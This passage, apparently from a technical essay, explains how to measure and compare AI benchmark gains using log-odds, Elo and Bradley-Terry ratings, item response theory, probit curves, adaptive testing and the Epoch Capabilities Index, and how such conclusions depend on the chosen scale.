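The rises from 90% to 95% and from 5% to 10% are mirror images, since one halves the failures and the other doubles the successes. A measure that treats both outcomes alike should give them the same size. Multiplying the success ratio by the error ratio achieves this:

(q / p) × (1 − p) / (1 − q) = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the new odds of success divided by the old odds. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds gain is the logarithm of the success ratio plus the logarithm of the error ratio. For both mirror-image rises, this is 0.69 + 0.05 ≈ 0.75, with each figure rounded separately.

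Near the ceiling, almost all of a log-odds gain comes from the error ratio. For the rise from 97% to 98.5%, the success ratio contributes 0.015 and the error ratio 0.693. Near zero, almost all of the gain comes from the success ratio. In the middle both contribute, with 0.18 from the success ratio and 0.22 from the error ratio for the rise from 50% to 60%. Log-odds therefore agree closely with error ratios for the best models on an easy test, and with success ratios for the first models to score above zero on a hard one.

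Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" only changes the sign of the log-odds, because ln[(1 − p) / p] = −ln[p / (1 − p)]. This is useful when it isn't obvious which outcome should count as success, as in a test of how often a model refuses requests.

Log-odds work well for comparing gains that start from different levels if a given improvement in ability multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor at every level. This is an assumption about models and tests that the algebra doesn't establish. The slope of the log-odds curve is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so a small change in score counts for 2.8 times as much at 90% as at 50%, and about 25 times as much at 99%. If the assumption is wrong, small differences between top models will look far too important.

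Log-odds also don't correspond to anything a user pays for or worries about. Nguyen and Fithian, who plotted success rates on this scale, call it "relatively unintuitive". Giving the odds themselves helps, because most people can make sense of "from 9:1 to 19:1", which describes the same change as a log-odds gain of 0.75.

### Elo ratings and the one-parameter model

Many leaderboards compare AI models in pairs, for example by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and publish Elo ratings, which are log-odds in different units. The usual statistical model behind these ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). The odds that i beats j are then π_i / π_j, and the log-odds are log π_i − log π_j.

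*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations of the model. One starts from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 2:1 and B beats C with odds of 3:1, then A should beat C with odds of 6:1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the log-odds for A against C must be the sum of those for A against B and B against C. This is possible for all competitors only if each has a single rating and the log-odds for any pair are the difference between their ratings. The requirement can fail in practice, as in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where no set of ratings can describe who beats whom.

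An Elo rating is the natural logarithm of the strength multiplied by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, plus a constant. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10:1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026) notes for its ratings of AI-built artifacts that compete in games. It centers its ratings on 1,000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1,500 for chatbots. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so a rating of 1,100 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,100 on another. The original chess system also updates ratings after every game. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) shows that this update is a way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model one result at a time.

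A benchmark question can play the part of an opponent, which the model "beats" by answering correctly. If all questions are equally hard, a rise from 50% to 60% is worth 70 Elo points, and a rise from 97% to 98.5% is worth 123. Replacing the opponent's strength with the difficulty of the question gives the one-parameter model of item response theory, also known as the Rasch model. The log-odds that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly are

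ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

When two AI models answer the same question, the difference in their log-odds is θ_new − θ_old, because b cancels out. On this assumption the difference in ability is the same on every question, easy or hard.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a second link between the two statistical models, which evaluators can use directly. When exactly one of two AI models answers a question correctly, the odds that it is the new one are e^(θ_new − θ_old), whatever the question's difficulty. An evaluator can therefore estimate θ_new − θ_old by dividing the number of questions that only the new model solved by the number that only the old one solved, then taking the natural logarithm.

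The same two scores can go with quite different estimates of the gain in ability. In the earlier example, the old model answered 178 of 198 questions correctly and the new one answered 188, so the log-odds gain calculated from the totals is 0.75. If the new model fixed 12 errors and made 2 new ones, the estimated ability gain is ln(12 / 2) = 1.79, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.3. If it fixed 20 and made 10 new ones, the estimate is ln(20 / 10) = 0.69, with an interval of about −0.1 to 1.5. The intervals are wide because the models differ on so few questions.

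### Why equal steps need equal discrimination

A question's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the question's difficulty. For a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty b, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b), so an ability gain of 1 raises them by a. If a model has a 50% chance on each of two questions and its ability rises by 1, its chance rises to 62% on a question with a discrimination of 0.5 and to 88% on one with a discrimination of 2.

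A given improvement in ability therefore produces the same log-odds step on all questions only if they have equal discrimination. The one-parameter model requires equal discrimination. The version Baker presents, quoted in *Frank Baker's "Basics of Item Response Theory"* (2002), fixes the discrimination a at 1.0 for every question and varies only the difficulty. Two-parameter models, which the next section covers, estimate a separately for each question or benchmark.

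The same problem arises with whole benchmarks. If a model gains 0.5 in log-odds on one benchmark and 2 on another, it may have improved more at the skill the second one tests, or the second may just be more sensitive to the same improvement. We can't tell which from the two gains alone.

### Tests that mix easy and hard questions

Log-odds can mislead even if every question has the same discrimination, because a benchmark score is an average over questions of different difficulty. For example, a test might have half its questions at difficulty 0 and half at difficulty 6, all with a discrimination of 1. Suppose five successive models have abilities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so each improves on the previous one by 2.

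| Ability | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average score | Point gain | Log-odds gain of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% | – | – |
| 4 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 10.1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 19.8 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 19.1 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 5.1 | 1.94 |

Ability rises steadily, but progress seems to accelerate sharply when measured by the log-odds of the average score. In the middle of the range, models answer nearly all the easy questions correctly but very few of the hard ones, so the score changes little. It rises quickly once they can answer the hard questions. Percentage points also mislead, because they make progress appear to speed up and then slow down. Calculating the log-odds separately for the hard questions gives a gain of exactly 2 each time.

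The size of the distortion follows from the formula for the slope. Let m be the average score and V the variance of the success probabilities across questions. If all questions have a discrimination of 1, a small gain in ability raises the log-odds of the average by this fraction of the gain:

1 − V / (m(1 − m))

The fraction is 1 if all questions are equally hard and lower otherwise, so the log-odds of an average score understate gains in ability. In the example, a model of ability 3 has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 5% chance for each hard one, and the fraction is 0.18. Near the ceiling, the fraction gets close to 1 because the model is likely to succeed on every question. If a benchmark also contains a few extremely hard questions, the fraction can drop again just below a perfect score, and progress will seem to stall.

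This matters for METR's time horizons because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that allows for these differences and calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a random task of a given length, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The two definitions agree at a 50% success rate, where these effects cancel out.

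Moss at first took METR's published 15 minutes to describe a task of average difficulty, and concluded that METR overstated the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. METR staff replied that their curve is closer to one for random tasks, because they fit it to all attempts at once, and Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR added that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Many task lengths are rough estimates, and the results may differ because Moss's model treated errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty. The size of the correction remains uncertain, but anyone who reports a success rate for "tasks of this length" should say whether they mean tasks of average difficulty or random tasks. Nguyen and Fithian use the definition for random tasks and average the logistic curve over the estimated spread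 of difficulties.

An evaluator who has results for individual questions can use other models' answers to group the questions by difficulty, then report the log-odds gain for each group. If the gains are similar across groups, one number is a fair summary. If only an average score is available, the log-odds gain depends on both the test and the model, and a sudden increase may only mean that models have started to answer the next cluster of similarly difficult questions.

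### The probit alternative

The main alternative to the logistic curve for linking ability to success is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, then z is the probit of a score of p. The probit of 50% is 0, and that of 97.7% is about 2. Using this curve for paired comparisons gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

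Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological argument that can lead to either curve. Suppose each competitor makes an impression that results from many small stimuli, and the stronger impression wins. The probit model follows if the impression is the average of the stimuli, and the logistic model follows if it is the largest of them. Nobody has shown that either account describes how an AI model answers questions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR's curve to mathematical programming problems, calls the logistic shape a convenient form, not a statement about how a model's reasoning gets worse as problems get harder.

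In the middle of the range the choice hardly matters, and fitted models are usually very similar. The difference is in the tails. Each additional "nine" of reliability adds about 2.3 to 2.4 in log-odds, whether from 90% to 99% or from 99.9% to 99.99%. In probits, the same steps add 1.04 and 0.63. The two scales can even disagree about which gain is larger:

| Rise | Log-odds gain | Probit gain |
|---|---|---|
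| 50% → 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 97% → 98.5% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 50% → 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% → 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.76 |

In log-odds, the rise from 97% to 98.5% is 75% larger than the rise from 50% to 60%, but in probits it is only 14% larger. The rise from 99% to 99.9% is slightly larger in log-odds than the rise from 50% to 90%, but much smaller in probits.

The logistic curve has heavier tails than the probit curve, so it predicts that strong models will fail on easy questions more often. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), this usually gives a better fit to real paired comparisons, and the logistic curve is also easier to compute with. That is a reason to prefer log-odds as a default, but it doesn't establish which curve is right for a particular benchmark near its ceiling. If the two curves have the same slope at 50% and a model's ability is 6 log-odds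 units above a question's difficulty, the logistic curve predicts one failure in about 400 attempts, and the probit curve predicts one in about 12,000. An evaluator would need about 1,200 such questions to expect three failures under the logistic curve, so a test with 198 questions is too small to show which curve is right.

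## Ability estimates from item response theory

The log-odds of a benchmark score depend only on how many questions a model answered correctly, but item response theory (IRT) can also take into account which ones. IRT uses the answers of many AI models to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then estimates each model's ability from those values.

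The one-parameter version from the previous section describes each question only by its difficulty b. The other versions add, in turn, the discrimination a, a floor c for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d for questions that even very strong models sometimes fail. Here each question has its own c and d, whereas earlier they described a whole benchmark. The table shows the chance of a correct answer at three ability levels for a question with b = 0 and, where they apply, a = 2, c = 0.25 and d = 0.95.

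| Version | Chance of a correct answer | Ability −3 | Ability 0 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% |
| Two-parameter | 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | 25.2% | 62.5% | 99.8% |
| Four-parameter | c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | 25.2% | 60% | 94.8% |

With a floor or a ceiling, the difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between the two limits, rather than 50%. The floor matters most for weak models and the ceiling for strong ones. A model with ability 3 would fail about once in 400 attempts under the two-parameter version and about once in 19 under the four-parameter version. The curves that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys also have both limits.

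### From a table of answers to an ability

Estimation starts with a response matrix, a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built theirs from public results of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. They dropped questions with an average accuracy above 95%, which do little to distinguish models, and questions whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score.

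Next, we find the question parameters that best fit the table, assuming that a model's answers are independent once we know its ability. Fitting thousands of questions at once takes a lot of computing, so Li and colleagues split them into sets of at least 100 and fitted each set separately. Every model had answered every set, so they could use the models' abilities to put all the sets on one scale.

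With the question parameters fixed, the ability estimate is the value of θ that makes a model's own row of answers most likely. In the two-parameter version, it solves this equation:

Σ aⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

Here uⱼ is 1 if the model answered question j correctly and 0 if not, and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance of a correct answer at ability θ. The left side is the number of correct answers, weighted by discrimination, and the right side is its expected value. If all questions have the same discrimination, two models with the same score on the same test get the same ability estimate, so the estimate is just the score on a different scale.

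If questions differ in discrimination, models with the same score can have different ability estimates, as Li and colleagues found among the models they evaluated. For example, a test might have 60 questions of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 0.5 and half with a discrimination of 2. Two models that each answer 50 questions correctly both score 0.833, but if one misses ten of the weakly discriminating questions and the other misses ten of the strongly discriminating ones, their estimated abilities are 2.0 and 0.6, respectively.

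In the two-parameter version, a model gets no more credit for solving a hard question than an easy one with the same discrimination, as long as the models answer the same questions, because the questions' difficulties don't appear on the left side of the equation. The three-parameter version gives less credit for a correct answer to a question far above the model's level, since it may be a lucky guess. The four-parameter version also penalizes a strong model less for missing an easy question, since the cause may be a slip or a wrong answer key. This can matter a lot near the top of a benchmark, where a model makes only a few errors.

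Among the models Li and colleagues evaluated, 23–31% moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small move in a list of over 3,000 models, but people may compare only the top ten on a leaderboard.

A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, just as it has no finite log-odds. One solution is to add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the answers, about how abilities are distributed. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 out of 100 questions, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. With a normal prior centered on 0, the most probable ability is 3.4 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 4.5 if it is 2. An evaluator who reports an ability for a perfect score should say which prior or correction produced it.

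### How much information the questions hold

The last step is the standard error. A question's information measures how much its answer helps to pin down a model's ability. In the two-parameter version, it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

A test's information is the sum of the information from each of its questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 / √(total information). With a discrimination of 1, a question gives the most information, 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. When the model's ability is 3 units above the question's difficulty, it has a 95.3% chance of answering correctly and the information falls to 0.045.

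The table applies this to a test of 100 questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and then adds 20 questions of difficulty 3.

| Ability | Expected score on the 100 questions | Standard error, 100 questions | Standard error with 20 harder questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.01 | 0.93 |

The harder questions barely change the standard error for the model of ability 0, which would fail nearly all of them. For the model of ability 3, they cut it by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.32. Adding 20 more questions of difficulty 0 instead would lower it only to 0.43, and reaching 0.32 would take about 111 of them.

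Two strong models can be hard to tell apart even after adding the 20 harder questions. If their abilities are 3 and 4, the gap between them is 1.1 times its standard error on the original test and 1.9 times on the extended one.

Guessing and faulty questions make the estimates less precise. On the original test, a floor of 25% raises the standard error at ability 3 from 0.47 to 0.55. A ceiling of 95% without a floor raises it to 0.68, because many of the strong model's errors then do not reflect its ability.

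High discrimination helps only when a model's ability is near a question's difficulty. For a model at that difficulty, a question with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1, but for a model 3 units above it, the question gives less than a quarter as much. A highly discriminating test therefore separates models very well at first but soon saturates.

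When all the questions are alike, as in the original test, the standard error equals the one given earlier for the log-odds of a score. IRT can make better use of questions that differ, but it can't add information the questions lack. If the best models fail only two or three questions on a benchmark, any estimate of the gap between them depends on those questions, however many easy ones they also answered.

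### Choosing questions for each model

Adaptive testing uses the information function to choose each question. The method of Li and colleagues starts with a question near ability 0, updates the estimate after each answer, and picks the next question at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 5,600 questions in their collection, ability estimates from about 41 questions differed by an average of 0.16 from estimates based on all the questions.

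Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested whether adaptive testing also delays saturation. They used the two-parameter version and saved copies of six language models from different points in their training. If training keeps improving a model, its score should rise from one copy to the next, so they calculated the rank correlation between the copies' order in training and their scores. The correlation is 1 if every later copy scores higher.

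OLMo2-7B's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions did not rise consistently during the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising to the end. Over the whole training run, the rank correlation with training progress was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive ability estimate. HellaSwag still had questions that could show the improvement, but the random sample included many that were already easy for the model.

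Hofmann and colleagues also separated the effect of the ability scale from that of choosing the questions. The table gives their rank correlations, averaged over six models and six benchmarks.

| Method | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Ability estimated from random questions | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ability estimated from adaptively chosen questions | 0.85 | 0.88 |

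Most of the improvement came from choosing the questions well when there were 100 of them, and from the ability scale when there were 500. Adaptive selection also made the results much steadier from one copy to the next. When both used 500 random questions, the ability scale alone gave slightly less steady results than accuracy.

Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty questions, since these tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues checked tests of 100 MMLU questions against the errors that Gema and colleagues had found. The adaptive tests contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled questions, compared with 0.75 for the random tests.

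But the method can only choose from the questions in the benchmark, and it estimates their difficulty from the answers of earlier models. If none of those models solved a question, we can tell only that it is hard. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such questions get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches these questions, and the old estimates can't be used to rank them by difficulty, so someone has to refit the parameters with results from stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues measured the delay in saturation on small models during training, which doesn't show that adaptive testing could separate today's best models on HellaSwag.

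### Stitching benchmarks together

Evaluators often have a model's overall benchmark scores but not its answers to individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore treats each benchmark as one large question and predicts its score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter curve, with a percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer. C is the ability estimate.

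The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The models can still be compared because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap. For example, if an old model was tested on X and Y, and a new one on Y and Z, their scores on Y link the two models. They also link X and Z, even though neither model was tested on both. To ensure enough overlap, the study used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

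Fitting the model means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The study fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, another commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

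On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. This puts o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and changing the scale's zero or unit would not alter that. The next section discusses whether equal gaps on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original study, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If we use these two values as the anchors, the gap of 0.84 becomes 20 ECI points, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60, would then have an ECI of about 125. The actual index uses newer data and a different fit, so its values differ somewhat.

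The index now covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models released since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the highest score in early November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. The scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its two anchors may change as new models and benchmarks are added.

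A benchmark's slope determines how many ECI points correspond to a given gain in its score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A rise from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. By the same formula, a rise from 90% to 95% takes 3.6 points on ARC-AGI and 9.3 on WeirdML, although the gains in percentage points, error ratio and log-odds are identical. At an ECI of 174, the curves predict scores of 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so of the two, only WeirdML can still distinguish between the best models.

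Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows the share of faulty questions, the highest possible score counts as 1. This is like using the four-parameter curve with the floor and ceiling set in advance. For the old version of FrontierMath's first three tiers, it uses an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 50% becomes 50/57, or about 88%. The correction assumes models never match a faulty answer key.

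In 2026 the index switched from least squares to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the switch. The published score is the average of the plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, so the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to the anchors.

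Least squares gives an error of one percentage point the same weight at every score. The new Bayesian fit gives it more weight near 0% and 100%, because it assumes that scores vary less there, with a spread proportional to √(p(1 − p)). It can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%.

Tim H (2026) criticizes this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The clipping value could matter because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ECI 11 points higher than a score of 99% under the formula. The effect on a model's published ECI should be smaller, because the fit allows for noise and uses other benchmarks too. Epoch AI also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which limits how much its ECI depends on perfect scores.

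Uncertainty about the ECI also grows near a benchmark's ceiling. In the simple model used in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is about five times as large at 95% because the curve is about a fifth as steep there, while the assumed noise in the score is the same. If the noise shrinks near the ceiling, as Epoch AI's new fit assumes, the uncertainty at 95% would be only about 1.7. The assumption about noise can therefore matter as much as the score in judging whether two leading models differ.

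### Whole benchmarks as single questions

Treating a benchmark as one question loses information about its contents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Least squares also gives a score on Cybench's 40 challenges the same weight as a score on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions. The Bayesian version of the ECI partly addresses this by estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark.

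A single S-shaped curve may also fit poorly if a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions. In the earlier example with two groups of questions, the average score nearly leveled off around 50% before rising again, and no choice of slope and difficulty can reproduce that shape. An evaluator who has the individual answers can fit the two groups separately and check whether this changes the models' estimated capabilities.

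### Calibration with too few models

Difficulty and slope are hardest to estimate for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models score well. If a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 2%, the benchmark could have a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 4, or a difficulty of 4.4 and a slope of 2. Results from stronger models would show which is right, but they aren't available when the benchmark is new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. Correcting them later can change the estimated capabilities of the best models, which depend heavily on scores on hard benchmarks.

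Fits with more parameters need more data. Li and colleagues found that an earlier method, TinyBenchmarks, which estimates up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models, fitted the answers very poorly. Their own fit, with one ability per benchmark and thousands of models, was acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. They also tested their question parameters on newer models and on model families left out of the fit, and report that the parameters carried over reasonably well. That supports using a calibration for some time after it was made, but the shortage of hard questions would still be a problem when measuring much stronger models.

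Translating a benchmark raises a different problem, because translation can change the questions. Hofmann and colleagues expect their method to extend to other languages if there are enough results in those languages to fit it. If translation made every question harder by 0.5, an evaluator who reused the original difficulties would underestimate every model's ability by 0.5, and the gaps between models would stay the same. But if it made wordplay questions much harder and didn't affect arithmetic questions, the gaps could change too. An evaluator can check for this by fitting the translated questions separately and comparing their difficulties with those of the originals.

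### One number for many skills

A single capability number explains benchmark scores fairly well on average. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on one with more than 40. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models tending to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a picture was taken. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results using one ability for all six of their benchmarks than using a separate ability for each.

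These differences can reverse the order of the leading models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. The overall index would mislead someone choosing a model for programming, even if its estimates were perfectly precise.

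The separate scores for mathematics and software engineering keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the overall fit and re-estimate each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this forces each field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

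### Which benchmarks go in

The overall ECI depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and these involve more mathematics and programming than most people's work does. If Epoch AI added ten programming tests, a model that is especially good at programming would tend to move up even though the model hadn't changed. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 more to calculate a separate index for that field.

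The mix of benchmarks also affects comparisons with other measures. According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 points on the ECI corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that either is right.

Each update refits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. To compare two models, an evaluator should take both scores from the same version of the index, since the difference between an old published score and a new one may partly reflect changes in the data or method. A report that gives an ECI gain should therefore include the version date, the uncertainty intervals, and the benchmarks each model was tested on.

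## Checking whether a conclusion depends on the scale

Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later gain is larger on this scale, but that comparison depends on the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score.

### How the link function sets the gaps

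Suppose we replace every capability number C with e^C and redraw each benchmark's curve against the new numbers. Every predicted score stays the same, so no amount of score data can help us choose between the two versions. But the gaps between capabilities change. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, but they become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is now 2.7 times the first. Any other function that always rises would also leave the predicted scores unchanged.

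The ECI removes this freedom by requiring every benchmark's curve to have the same logistic shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Benchmark scores can show whether such a scale fits well, but not whether equal steps on it are equal amounts of capability. In practice, several shapes may fit the scores about equally well.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the relationship between capability and score with a logistic curve, as a smooth approximation to a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. In an appendix comparing the two, R-squared (the share of the variation in scores that a fit explains) is 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. Two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC, slightly favor the logistic curve. The study concludes that both do similarly well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on data left out of it.

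The two curves imply very different capability gains near the ceiling. The table shows the gain each implies on a single benchmark, counting a rise from 50% to 60% as 1.

| Rise | Clipped straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% → 95% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% → 99% | 0.4 | 4.1 |

The rise from 95% to 99% is less than half as large as the rise from 50% to 60% in percentage points, but about four times as large in log-odds. An index that combines many benchmarks should depend less on the choice of scale, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark often has a middling score on another, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. This doesn't help if the model is near the ceiling on most of the benchmarks in the index.

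### What survives every rescaling

By definition, order-preserving transformations of a scale do not change the rankings on it. Some comparisons between gains on the same test also hold under every such transformation. One positive gain is larger than another under all of them only if the range between its starting and ending scores contains the other's range.

A rise from 50% to 90% is larger than one from 60% to 80% on every order-preserving scale. The first rise contains the second, plus the gains from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 90%, and every such scale gives those additional gains a size above zero.

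If neither gain's score range contains the other's, the order of the scores can't settle which gain is larger. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% and one from 70% to 90% overlap only between 70% and 80%. A scale that stretches the range from 50% to 70% enough makes the first gain larger, and one that stretches the range from 80% to 90% enough makes the second larger. Both scales keep all the scores in order.

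Each new record's gain is measured from the previous record, so the ranges of successive gains meet end to end and neither contains the other. The common claim that progress on a benchmark sped up or slowed down from one record to the next therefore cannot hold on every order-preserving scale. The exception is a complete halt, because a gain of zero is smaller than any positive gain on all such scales.

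Rankings based on averages can also change with the scale. Suppose model X scores 50% and 99% on two tests, and model Y scores 60% and 95%. Y has the higher average score, 77.5% against 74.5%, but X has the higher average log-odds, 2.30 against 1.67. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if one model does at least as well as the other on every test.

### Testing a claim on several scales

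Most claims about the size of gains will fail the strict test. An evaluator can still find out how much a claim depends on the scale:

1. Write the claim as a comparison of two gains, with the old and new scores for each.
2. Check whether one score range contains the other. If it does, only sampling error and faulty questions can threaten the claim.
3. If it doesn't, calculate both gains in percentage points, error ratios, log-odds and probits, for each plausible ceiling.
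4. Report which scales support the claim, and how unequal percentage points would have to be to reverse it.

Suppose three successive models score 60%, 80% and 90%, and someone claims that progress slowed. Guessing doesn't help on this test, but the ceiling could be anywhere from 95% to 100%.

| Scale | 60% → 80%, ceiling 100% | 80% → 90%, ceiling 100% | 60% → 80%, ceiling 95% | 80% → 90%, ceiling 95% |
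|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Error ratio | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Probit | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The claim that the gain from 60% to 80% is larger than the gain from 80% to 90% holds in percentage points and probits, whether the ceiling is 100% or 95%. It fails in error ratios with both ceilings, and in log-odds it holds only with a ceiling of 100%. The claim reverses if an average point between 80% and 90% represents more than twice as much capability as an average point between 60% and 80%. In log-odds, it represents 1.7 times as much with a ceiling of 100% and 2.1 times as much with a ceiling of 95%.

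A fair report would say that the gain in score fell from 20 points to 10, and that the evidence doesn't show whether capability gains also shrank. The evaluator shouldn't go with the majority of the four scales, since agreement among three of them only reflects which scales the evaluator happened to include. If one scale fits the purpose, such as percentage points for a fixed number of attempts, the evaluator should base the conclusion on that scale.

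For a claim based on a fitted index, the equivalent check is to refit the index with another link function and see whether the claim still holds. The original study's code is public, so others can refit its index with the clipped line.

### Whether the ECI is linear in capability

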